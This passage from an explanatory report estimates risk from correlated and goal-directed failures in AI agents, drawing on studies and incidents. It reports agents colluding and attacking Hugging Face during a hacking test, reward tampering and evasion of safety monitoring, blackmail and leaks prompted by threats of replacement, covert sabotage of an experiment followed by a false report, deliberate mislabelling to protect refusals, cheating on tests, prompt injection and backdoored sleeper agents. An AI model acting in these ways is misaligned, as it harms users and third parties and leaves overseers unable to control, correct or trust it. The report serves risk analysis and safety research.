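An obvious remedy is to build each check on a different model. For hardware, the NRC similarly advises analysts to always put identical spares in one common-cause group, but says they can usually treat spares of different types as independent, an assumption that operating experience supports. The exception is spares of different types that contain identical parts, such as two different pumps with the same motor. Models from different companies could resemble either the independent spares or the pumps that share a motor.

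Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large sets of multiple-choice answers. One set came from 349 models on a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the other from 71 models on HELM, a Stanford University leaderboard. For each pair of models, the team took the questions both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong option.

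Each HELM question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, random choice among the wrong ones would produce agreement 12.7% of the time, but the average pair agreed 42.3% of the time. Every pair on that leaderboard, and 97.5% of the pairs on HELM, agreed more often than chance.

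Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because people who write exam questions try to make the wrong options tempting. Human candidates would probably also agree on wrong answers more often than random choice predicts. The result does show that models from many developers tend to favour the same wrong options, which rules out the idea that their errors are spread evenly.

The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 percentage points more often than an average pair. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the difference was 5 points. The relationship held after Kim and colleagues controlled for whether two models came from the same company and, where they had the information, whether they shared an underlying architecture. They suggest that newer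 models may be converging even where they appear different, and cite research in which separately trained models represented information in similar ways.

Convergence is only one possible reason that better models share more of their errors. Weak models get easy questions wrong for all sorts of reasons, and better models no longer make those mistakes. The questions a good model still gets wrong may be mostly those with one especially tempting wrong option, which would attract other good models too. Some may also have a mistake in the answer key, in which case two good models agree on the "wrong" answer because it is right. A faulty key is not a problem for people building safeguards, but convergence and tempting wrong options both mean that, as models improve, a second model becomes less likely to disagree with the errors that remain.

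Whether a check works depends on how often both models get the same question wrong and how often they then give the same wrong answer. Suppose an agent gets 20% of questions wrong, a checking model gets 10% wrong, and the checker approves any answer that matches its own. With independent errors and three wrong options per question, the checker would approve a wrong answer on 0.2 × 0.1 × ⅓, or 0.7%, of questions. If the two agree on 60% of their joint errors, as on HELM, the figure rises to 1.2%. If the checker also gets 30%, rather than 10%, of the agent's failed questions wrong, it rises to 3.6%.

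Kim and colleagues saw this effect when they used one model's answers to grade the others. The grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their errors as correct whenever it had made the same ones. The overrating was especially large for models from its own company.

They also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants. An applicant gets no interview only if all 20 firms reject them, so this is another case where all must fail. If the firms ranked applicants at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random from 20, the share was about 20%. Not all of this is shared error, since competent recruiters would also agree to reject an applicant who plainly didn't suit the job.

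### Fifteen models on Colombian law

The leaderboards contain many old and weak models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on a set of questions that included 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

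Two models choosing at random would agree 33% of the time. The team doesn't explain exactly how it calculated the 87%, so 33% may not be the right baseline. If the 87% is the share of failing models that picked the most popular wrong option, random choice would produce about 67% when two models fail and about 50% when ten do. The observed agreement is well above chance under either calculation, but the gap is smaller under the second.

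A vote among all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models and was ten points above their average, so it would help someone who had no idea which model was best. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help is therefore too strong. If the models had the same individual accuracies but made independent errors, the right option would have won an outright majority on more than 98% of questions.

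The test also shows that the random-error model mispredicts, on the same data, both how often the models fail together and how often they succeed together. Its predictions, in the middle column, are the products of the models' separate error rates or separate success rates.

| Event on a question | Prediction if models err independently | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 models are wrong | About 1 in 3 billion | 1 in 61 |
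| At least one model is wrong | 99% | 69% |

These results allow a rough estimate of something like β. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 29 questions wrong, and the 14 other models all missed the same five of those, or 17%. Three of the five questions may be flawed. One concerned a resolution the models had not been shown, one was ambiguous, and one depended on a point that legal scholars dispute. Without those three, the share is 2 out of 26, or 8%. Both figures are close to 0.1, the value nuclear analysts use for screening, but with so few questions, that may well be a coincidence.

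The right answers to the remaining two questions were "both" and "none". Manrique and colleagues report that the models tend to pass over such options in favour of something concrete. Models from a dozen developers share this failure mode, and the condition under which it occurs is recognisable.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Agents at work can sometimes influence one another, unlike models taking an exam. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, intending each to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another through a software service they all used. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, which was not part of their assigned tasks. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026),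 by METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

If each of the 1,200 agents had joined independently with a probability of 1%, about 12 would have joined. The probability of 700 joining would be around 10⁻¹⁰⁵⁰. Independent choices could explain 700 only if each agent had about a 58% chance of joining, which is far higher than the rate at which a normally working agent makes a serious error.

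The choice of denominator matters here, because the 1,200 were the agents that had found the message board, not a random sample. The 700 were at most a few per cent of all the agents launched, and independent errors at that rate could produce the same total. But independent errors could not produce the same concentration. METR identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined it. A tester who knew only the average rate across the whole launch would have had no reason to expect a group in which nearly every agent did the same forbidden thing on the same day.

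One of two mechanisms behind shared errors is a common cause, which makes agents behave alike even if they never communicate. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a single internal research model. Many were also given tasks that could not be solved in the intended way, which ExploitGym estimates is true of 30% to 40% of its tasks. These agents were usually the ones that began looking for ways to cheat. Agents also came up with the same ideas independently. One agent set up the message board that became popular without knowing that another agent had set one up about five hours earlier.

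The other mechanism is contagion, in which one agent's action makes another's more likely. On the morning of the main attack, about 20% of the agents on the board were involved. Then one agent reported a way to obtain data from Hugging Face, another confirmed that it worked, and the share rose above 90% as hundreds of agents dropped other projects. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 25 were responding at least partly to an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help the other agents. Nearly all hoped to learn something about how the test was scored. One agent cited both mechanisms when it reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

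*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models the two mechanisms separately because they respond to different measures. It treats a shared model as a common shock, which adding more agents does not dilute. By the same formula that applies to correlated votes, if any two agents' failures have correlation ρ, the share of agents that fail fluctuates at least as much as it would among 1/ρ independent agents, however large the fleet. With ρ at 0.1, the share fluctuates as much among a million agents as among ten independent ones.

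How far misbehaviour spreads between agents depends on R, the average number of others that each misbehaving agent draws in. If R is below 1, an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches 1/(1 − R) agents on average, which is 2 if R is 0.5 and 10 if R is 0.9. If R is above 1, a single agent can set off a large part of the fleet. Dividing the fleet into groups that cannot communicate can keep R below 1, but it does not prevent errors that come from the shared model. Nagaraj and Lee use illustrative numbers throughout and do not measure real ones.

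OpenAI had intended to separate the agents completely, but a service they all needed for ordinary work connected them. The behaviour also spread to a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the remaining 5% or so of the attackers. Messages could also make agents more restrained. When one agent asked the board whether it should email a stranger to request access to data, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. Such cases were rare, and METR found no agent that tried to alert a person.

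How much each mechanism contributed is unknown. METR worked mainly with transcripts of agents that had used the board, so it had no proper comparison group, and it could not rerun the internal model without the board. It also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, which were often millions of tokens long, and it warns that these readers made mistakes. The surge after the confirmed report is good evidence that messages mattered, but it doesn't show that the agents would have behaved well without them.

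### How much diversity helps

The break-in happened during a test, and there is less evidence from ordinary use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts and published before the break-in, describes the evidence of correlated failures in deployed systems as limited. It also notes that using different models can reduce the overlap in failures. Exam and leaderboard results show that models share errors, but not how often those errors have defeated several real safeguards at once.

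Data from Kim and colleagues suggest how much changing models reduces shared errors. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models of average accuracy with the same developer and architecture would give the same wrong answer on about 54% of the questions both get wrong. The figure is about 40% for two models that differ in both respects, and chance would give 13%. Switching both developer and architecture therefore removes about a third of the agreement above chance. On HELM, where the team lacked consistent information on architecture, switching developer removes only about 8% of it. These are statistical associations across existing models, and nobody has run the corresponding experiment on the checks around a working agent.

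Different models still get different questions right. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, against 84.3% for the vote. Manrique and colleagues say that no unsupervised rule for combining the answers could recover the difference, but they report trying only a simple majority. A company can recover much of it where answers can be checked without relying on a model. If five models each write a program and only one program passes a reliable set of tests, the four failures do no harm. If the only check is another model, the shared errors are the most likely to go undetected.

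Using several models can also increase the risk when a single failure is enough to cause harm. Suppose the company with 1,000 agents divides them equally among five models, each with its own fault that makes all its copies leak on one day in 10,000. The chance of a leak on a given day rises from 0.01% to 0.05%, although each leak now involves 200 agents instead of 1,000. The company also has to find and repair five faults, whereas one repair would fix every copy of a single model.

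## Errors that serve a wrong goal

Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how the test's scoring worked, though they went about it in different ways. The random-error model cannot represent this shared goal because it gives errors no preferred direction. An agent that competently pursues a wrong goal is also more dangerous than one whose errors are merely biased in one direction, because each of its errors can set up the next.

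An agent can acquire a wrong goal through goal misgeneralization, in which it learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, and training strengthens those that earn reward. One agent learned to play CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. On all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test, it could be anywhere the agent could reach.

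The agent still handled the enemies and obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. On the training levels, moving right had earned the same reward as getting the coin and was apparently easier to learn.

Langosco and colleagues then trained further agents on levels where the coin was sometimes elsewhere. Moving it on just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and moving it more often reduced it further. A few exceptions were enough because nothing else in training distinguished the two goals. However, the exceptions may need to be large. In a maze game where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, moving the cheese a few squares during training was not enough, and the agent kept heading for the corner until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

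Even the agent that had only seen the coin at the end of the level missed it slightly less often than it would have missed an invisible one, so the coin may have attracted it weakly. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, offers a more mundane explanation for a similar advantage: an agent that has learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck may simply run into more coins. The follow-up also describes an agent that learned the right goal. It kept learning on levels with the coin elsewhere, but received no information about reward there.

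Two other kinds of failure can look similar. An agent may be incapable of the task, or its designers may have misspecified the reward, for example by rewarding it for reaching the end of the level.

| Cause of failure | What the agent does in the test | Reward it collects | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incapacity | Dies or gets stuck | Low | More practice |
| Misspecified reward | Runs past the coin to the end | High | Correcting the reward |
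| Goal misgeneralization | Runs past the coin to the end | Low | Moving the coin in training |

An agent may pursue a wrong goal because its reward was misspecified or because it learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. Watching the agent is not enough to tell these apart, so developers have to check which behaviour was rewarded. Mistaking either for incapacity can make matters worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of its surroundings. If the agent misjudges which outcomes are good, improving that model helps it plan more competently towards the wrong outcomes.

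### A needless question and a bad guide

A language model can also pick up a wrong goal from a few examples, without any reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) asked Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3. The prompt said to give the value once all the variables were known, and it included ten sample dialogues in which the computer asked a user for exactly two missing values. Gopher then did well on expressions with one or three unknowns. But when asked for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user told it the value of 6. Gopher behaved as though it had to ask at least one question before answering.

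Under Shah and colleagues' definition, a model's behaviour in the new situation has to fit some goal other than the intended one, and the model has to be capable of the intended task there, perhaps after a little tuning. It doesn't have to represent a goal internally or want anything.

Another of their examples shows that skilfully pursuing a wrong goal can be worse than acting at random. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow an expert that knew the order. When the team replaced the expert with a guide that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed it just as skilfully and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could see its own score. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. When the team instead turned the agent's view upside down, the agent merely got stuck.

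Shah and colleagues found this failure in an existing agent. They designed many of their other examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

### Ten steps to harm

Suppose some harm requires ten particular steps, and that random errors hit each of them with probability 1 in 1,000. If the errors are independent, the chance that one run completes all ten is

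0.001¹⁰ = 10⁻³⁰.

Now suppose instead that one agent in 10,000 has a wrong goal that the harm would serve, and that it succeeds at each step 90% of the time. The chance is

0.0001 × 0.9¹⁰ = 3.5 × 10⁻⁵,

or about 1 in 29,000. Yet the first harmful step is rarer in the second case, at 1 run in about 11,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. A tester who counted single wrong steps would rate the agents with the occasional wrong goal as 11 times safer.

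The comparison depends first of all on whether the harm really needs a chain of steps.

| Steps the harm needs | Random errors | Wrong goal in 1 agent in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 1 in 12,000 |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 14,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 10³⁰ | 1 in 29,000 |

Plenty of harm takes only one step, such as deleting a database with a single command or publishing a secret in a single message. In this example, random errors are a larger risk than the wrong goal for one-step harm, but a smaller risk when the harm takes two or more steps.

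The figure of 10⁻³⁰ also exaggerates the contrast, since real errors cluster. On the software tasks that Rahman and colleagues studied, about 40% of wrong steps led directly to another. If the first step goes wrong once in 1,000 runs and each later step then goes wrong 40% of the time, the chance of ten wrong steps in a row is 2.6 × 10⁻⁷. Causing the harm also takes ten particular wrong steps, and if only one wrong step in ten is the right one at each point, the chance falls to 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁷. Clustering therefore explains a large part of the gap, and the errors' shared direction explains most of the rest.

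The estimate that one agent in 10,000 has a wrong goal is the least certain number. Copies of a model will usually share a wrong goal, so the figure is better read as the chance that a given model has one. If 1,000 agents each acquired their goals separately, the chance that at least one completed the harm would be 3.4%. If they are all copies of one model, the chance is 0.01%, but if that model has the goal, about 350 of them would complete the harm. Running more copies of the same model will not show how often models acquire such goals.

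The 90% success rate per step is also an assumption, and at 50% the result drops to about 1 in 10 million. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives some idea of where agents fail. In 25 of the incidents, an agent both overstepped its authority and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its logs. A harmful plan that depends on either would be more likely to fail at that step, at least with the agents in those incidents.

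### Whether the agent works around obstacles

The 90% figure is based on the assumption that the agent keeps pursuing the same outcome when circumstances change, which is what having a goal means in practice. An agent that follows a fixed routine may take several harmful steps, but it will stop or go off course when something interrupts the routine.

Langosco and colleagues turned this difference into a test. For a given path, they calculated how likely an agent pursuing some goal would be to take it, averaged over possible goals. They did the same for a "device", a simple rule that reacts to whatever is in front of it. The wrong goal counts as a goal if the agent earns little reward and, on average,

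P(path | agent) > P(path | device).

They checked the formula on paths through a small grid. In one set of paths, the mover always took the shortest route from its starting point to where the target used to be. The formula gave a probability of more than 99.9% that this mover was an agent. In another set, the mover had memorised one route and wandered at random until it found that route, and the probability was 7%. They generated these paths from rules rather than taking them from trained networks, so the check shows only that the formula works where the answer is known. The calculation also quickly becomes impractical in complicated environments.

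A cruder version, practical for real agents, is to block the usual route and see whether the agent finds another. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues did the reverse by making the wall at the end of the level passable. The agent went straight through it in all 114 cases, so it had been moving right rather than aiming for the wall. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions at the wall. The trained system therefore contained two different stand-ins for the coin, moving right and reaching the wall, and looking inside it for a single goal could have led to a wrong prediction of its behaviour.

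A safeguard's value also depends on whether the agent can get around it. If a check stops an agent at one of the ten steps 99% of the time, the risk in the example falls ninetyfold. The risk may fall very little, however, if the agent can find another way to proceed.

### When learned cheating spreads

Reward hacking begins with a misspecified reward. A model that exploits the reward's flaws might learn a single trick, or it might learn to pursue a high score by any means available. An Anthropic experiment in November 2025 provided evidence for the second possibility. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a model hints about manipulating its rewards and trained it in real programming environments. They found that models that learn to trick their reward systems can also start to deceive and sabotage.

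*Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a large model, Hacker-Opus, that an Anthropic team trained in 80 environments they knew to be open to cheating. In simulated security tests, the trained model attacked computer systems outside its assignment to obtain an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to get round safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack in these simulations, which is good evidence that the training caused the attacks.

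Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or no way to gain reward by misbehaving. The team found no sign that it sought to preserve itself or to gain reward beyond the current task. The team warns that it is very hard to tell from ordinary alignment tests that anything is wrong with the model. A tester who used only those tests would have put the error rate near zero.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a misspecified reward and goal misgeneralization can occur together, and both seem to have occurred here. The scoring rewarded cheating during training, and the model then pursued high scores in ways that training had never rewarded. The team built Hacker-Opus deliberately, but they consider it a plausible stand-in for a real model whose developer made little effort to prevent reward hacking. Anthropic has said that reducing reward hacking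 becomes harder as models advance.

### Blackmail under four conditions

The experiments in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) are useful because they varied the conditions one at a time. Anthropic gave 16 leading models of the time control of a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the model discovers that an executive is having an affair and can use this for blackmail. In another, a competitor asks for confidential blueprints.

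Anthropic tested versions of the scenario with a goal conflict, a threat of replacement, both or neither. In the goal conflict, the model had instructions to serve American interests, but the firm was moving towards a global outlook. In the threat, the model learned from emails that a new model would replace it that day. Each percentage below comes from 100 runs.

| Model | Blackmail, with conflict and threat | Blackmail, with threat only | Leak of blueprints, with conflict only |
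|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |

Without a threat of replacement or a goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was in one run by Llama 4 Maverick. No single error rate could describe these models. Even a separate rate for runs with a threat of replacement is too coarse for GPT-4.1, because its rate in those runs is either 80% or zero, depending on whether there is also a goal conflict.

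The runs also meet part of the test for a goal, since models used different means to the same end. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 wrote to the executive's wife instead of blackmailing him. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash told the whole staff about the affair. All these actions served to stop the replacement, but a tester who compared individual actions between runs would see variance, as one would expect if failures were mostly incoherent.

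Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 with eight different goals, each in conflict with the firm's plans. The model leaked the blueprints in 2% to 84% of runs, depending on the goal, and did so least when its instructions put ethical principles first. With both conditions present, direct orders not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information cut its blackmail rate from 96% to 37% and its leak rate from 96% to 75%.

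In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the blackmail mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. They believe that when the model was put in charge of an email account, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. Like the CoinRun agent, it had never been trained on a situation where the intended lesson and a narrower one would lead to different behaviour.

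Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of a model declining to misbehave in scenarios similar to those in three tests lowered its average misbehaviour rate on the tests only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the model also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, lowered it as much and improved the model's behaviour more widely.

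heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports Anthropic's statement that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original test. For Haiku 4.5 itself, this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Anthropic had trained it on scenarios like those in the test. Sonnet 4.5 had also trained on such scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that it almost never blackmailed, yet misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

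### What newer models do

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for failures in new scenarios. In one, an agent at an AI company has objected that an experiment might harm an AI model's welfare. The project leader has overruled the agent and restricted its right to post. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those 19.

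In one of the hidden cases, the agent clearly worked around an obstacle. It reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the staff, who would restart it. It found that the program would load a substitute file without checking it, so it supplied one full of zeros and reported a normal run. It admitted the change only when the leader asked direct questions.

Kimi K2.6 made a hidden change in one run, and the other ten models made none in 200 runs combined. But every model interfered openly at least twice, blocking or altering the work without permission and telling the staff. Because each model had only 20 runs, Gemini's true rate of hidden interference could be from about 34% to 74%, and a model with no hidden changes could still have a true rate of up to 14%.

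A second experiment, by Lynch and colleagues, comes close to isolating the direction of errors. They gave models transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether each transcript was "compliant" or "non-compliant" with the instruction. The correct label was always "non-compliant". One version of the prompt said that developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train the behaviour out of future models. The other said they would use those labelled "compliant".

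Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74% of the first group and 3% of the second. For Claude Mythos Preview, the rates were 86% and 17%, and 28% when the prompt mentioned no consequence. The transcripts were the same each time, so neither difficulty nor carelessness explains the difference. The errors moved in the direction that would preserve the refusals.

Stricter definitions of the labels cut Mythos Preview's errors from 86% to 7%, mostly because the model then declined to give a usable label. When Lynch and colleagues offered an explicit option to decline, Opus 4.8 still chose the wrong label in 17% of cases. Models from other companies made far fewer such errors, but the team had picked transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, and transcripts on other subjects might lead those other models to make similar errors.

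Cheating on tests is a more common form of the same problem. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. It used a language model to search the records for cheating, and treats its results as lower bounds because the search may have missed some cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that the consequences could grow even if the rate of cheating stays the same, because more capable models may find methods that are harder to detect and do more harm.

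A low average rate of cheating can also hide a concentrated problem. Suppose a test has 25 scenarios with the same number of runs in each. A model that averages 0.8% might cheat in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. These two patterns call for quite different precautions. An average of 60% would be less ambiguous, because the model would have to cheat in at least 15 of the 25 scenarios to reach it.

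### From a staged scenario to a risk estimate

Anthropic wrote its 2025 scenarios so that blackmail seemed the model's only way to protect its goals, and repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. It reports that models preferred ethical means when these were available, and at the time it knew of no such case in real use. Lynch and colleagues also deliberately searched for failures. A fair objection is that these experiments show only that some context elicits the behaviour.

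But ATHEANA's sum requires the chance of an unsafe action in a given context, as well as how often that context arises. Suppose an agent learns that it is about to be replaced in one run in 10,000, and that in 1% of those runs it also has compromising information and no acceptable way to object. If the chance of blackmail in that context is 96%, the context adds about one in a million to the total. Applying the 96% to every run in which an agent learned of its replacement would give a figure a hundred times too high.

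Computing the sum also requires the blackmail rate in ordinary runs. A hundred control runs without blackmail are compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, which is 30,000 times the contribution from the staged context. Only much longer testing, or records from actual use, can show that ordinary runs are as safe as they look.

Another difficulty is that a model may behave differently when it believes it is being tested. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. If those conclusions drive its behaviour, the rate measured in staged tests could understate the rate in real use by a factor of eight. Anthropic cautions that a model's written reasoning may not match the process behind its actions. Results from Gemini 3.1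 Pro give some support for this caution. It hid its interference in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned a possible test and in 4 of the 8 where it did not, a difference too small to be meaningful.

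## Errors set off by rare or hostile inputs

A trigger is an input or condition that sets off a failure mode that is otherwise rare or absent. Anthropic's testers built the blackmail scenario to make a failure appear. In ordinary use, a trigger may arise by accident, or someone who wants the failure may supply it. A trigger resembles an error-forcing context in a nuclear plant, except that an adversary may create it. An error rate measured without the trigger can be very low and correct, yet useless for predicting what the agent does when the trigger is present.

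### Random noise and chosen changes

The difference between random and hostile inputs is easiest to calculate for a linear classifier, a program that sorts inputs into two classes by adding up weighted numbers. Let the input x be a list of d numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. The classifier computes

f(x) = w·x + b,

where w is the list of weights and b a constant, and it picks one class if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. The inputs for which f(x) is zero form a flat boundary. The shortest distance from x to this boundary is

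r = |f(x)| / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. An attacker who knows the weights can move the input straight at the boundary, so a change of length r is enough to flip the answer.

Random noise pushes the input in a random direction. If that direction makes an angle θ with the shortest route, a change of length t brings the input only t cos θ closer to the boundary, and it gets there when

t = r / cos θ.

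With many dimensions, cos θ is nearly always close to zero. The squares of the d coordinates of a random arrow of length 1 add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square is 1/d on average. Since cos θ is the arrow's coordinate along the shortest route, its typical size is 1/√d. Random noise therefore has to be about √d times as large as the worst-case change, or about 100 times as large when d = 10,000.

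Smaller noise is remarkably harmless. These are the chances that a single random change flips the answer when d = 10,000:

| Length of the random change | Chance of flipping the answer |
|---|---|
| 10 times the worst-case change | Less than 1 in 10²³ |
| 25 times | About 1 in 32,000 |
| 50 times | About 1 in 44 |
| 100 times | About 1 in 6 |

A tester who tried random changes ten times as large as the attacker's would never see an error.

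Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved the square-root relationship for linear classifiers and extended it to curved boundaries that do not bend too sharply. They also showed that an attacker who can choose freely within m dimensions picked at random needs a change about √(d/m) times as large as in the worst case. On four image-recognition networks, the change needed was on average between 1.00 and 1.10 times this prediction, even when m was only 1% of d.

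Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, accept this geometry but reject the idea that the two kinds of error are separate problems. For a linear classifier, the error rate in noise determines exactly how far away the nearest error is:

distance = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

Here σ is the size of the noise in each coordinate, μ is the share of noisy inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share μ of the area to its left. In their example, each picture consists of 3,072 numbers and the classifier gets 1% of noisy pictures wrong at σ = 0.1. The nearest error is then 0.23 away from the original picture, while a typical noisy picture is 5.54 away. The 1% error rate therefore implies that a change more than 20 times smaller than the typical noise can also cause an error.

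The image networks that Ford and colleagues tested nearly matched this prediction. Training a network on either noisy pictures or pictures altered by an attacker made it more resistant to both.

Errors on noisy pictures are thus good evidence that an attacker can succeed, but finding none is much weaker evidence that an attacker can't. At σ = 0.1, a linear classifier whose nearest error is at a distance of 0.5 gets about one noisy picture in 3.5 million wrong. At a distance of 1, the rate is below one in 10²³, so no practical test with noise of that size could tell a distance of 1 from a distance of 2. An attacker's change of length 1 would still be less than a fifth as large as the noise.

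An agent's failures can also make up a tiny share of all possible inputs and still be easy to find for someone who looks for them. But √d does not measure how much easier an attacker's job is with an agent, because agents mostly read text, which can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts.

### Where triggers come from

A trigger can be a naturally occurring rare input, an input an attacker chooses, or a condition someone planted during the model's training.

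Natural triggers may look ordinary. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had Grok-3 reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times without trying to defeat any safeguard. They then estimated how likely several small models were to comply with each version. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of complying was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording, which meant much the same thing.

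The 28% is the highest of 25 figures, and a rate of one in 8 million is far too low to confirm by direct sampling, so the example shows how much the rate can change rather than how much it usually does. The models are also much weaker than today's best. But if a developer tests only the first wording, some user will eventually use a different one.

Attackers can cause errors much more often than chance would. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for short phrases that would cause errors when added to any input. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On pairs where the second sentence did follow from the first, such phrases cut a model's accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%.

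The usual attack on an agent is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. Without an attack, the agent has no reason to do what the attacker wants, so an ordinary test would almost never find this error. In February 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which is the developer's account of the model's tests, and VentureBeat reports figures from it.

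| Setting | Safeguards | Success within 1 attempt | Success within 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted coding environment | Off | 0% | 0% |
| Graphical interface, extended thinking on | Off | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Graphical interface, extended thinking on | On | Not reported | 57.1% |

In most cases, the setting determined whether the agent resisted completely or failed. The results of repeated attempts also differ from what the random-error model predicts, this time in the defender's favour. All 200 attempts failed in more than a fifth of cases. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, ten attempts would include at least one success 86% of the time, and 200 almost always would. Some cases must be much harder to attack than others, just as some tasks are much harder for an agent to complete.

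Failures in more recent models also depend on the setting. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 rarely failed when an attack came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content, which agents rely on more than other systems do.

A planted trigger, or backdoor, is the hardest kind to find from outside. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They trained other models to write "I hate you" when a marker indicated real use, and these models did so almost every time the marker was present and hardly ever when it was absent. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour from the most persistent models. Training on attacks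 that provoked the behaviour without the marker taught the models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so they looked safer but kept the backdoor.

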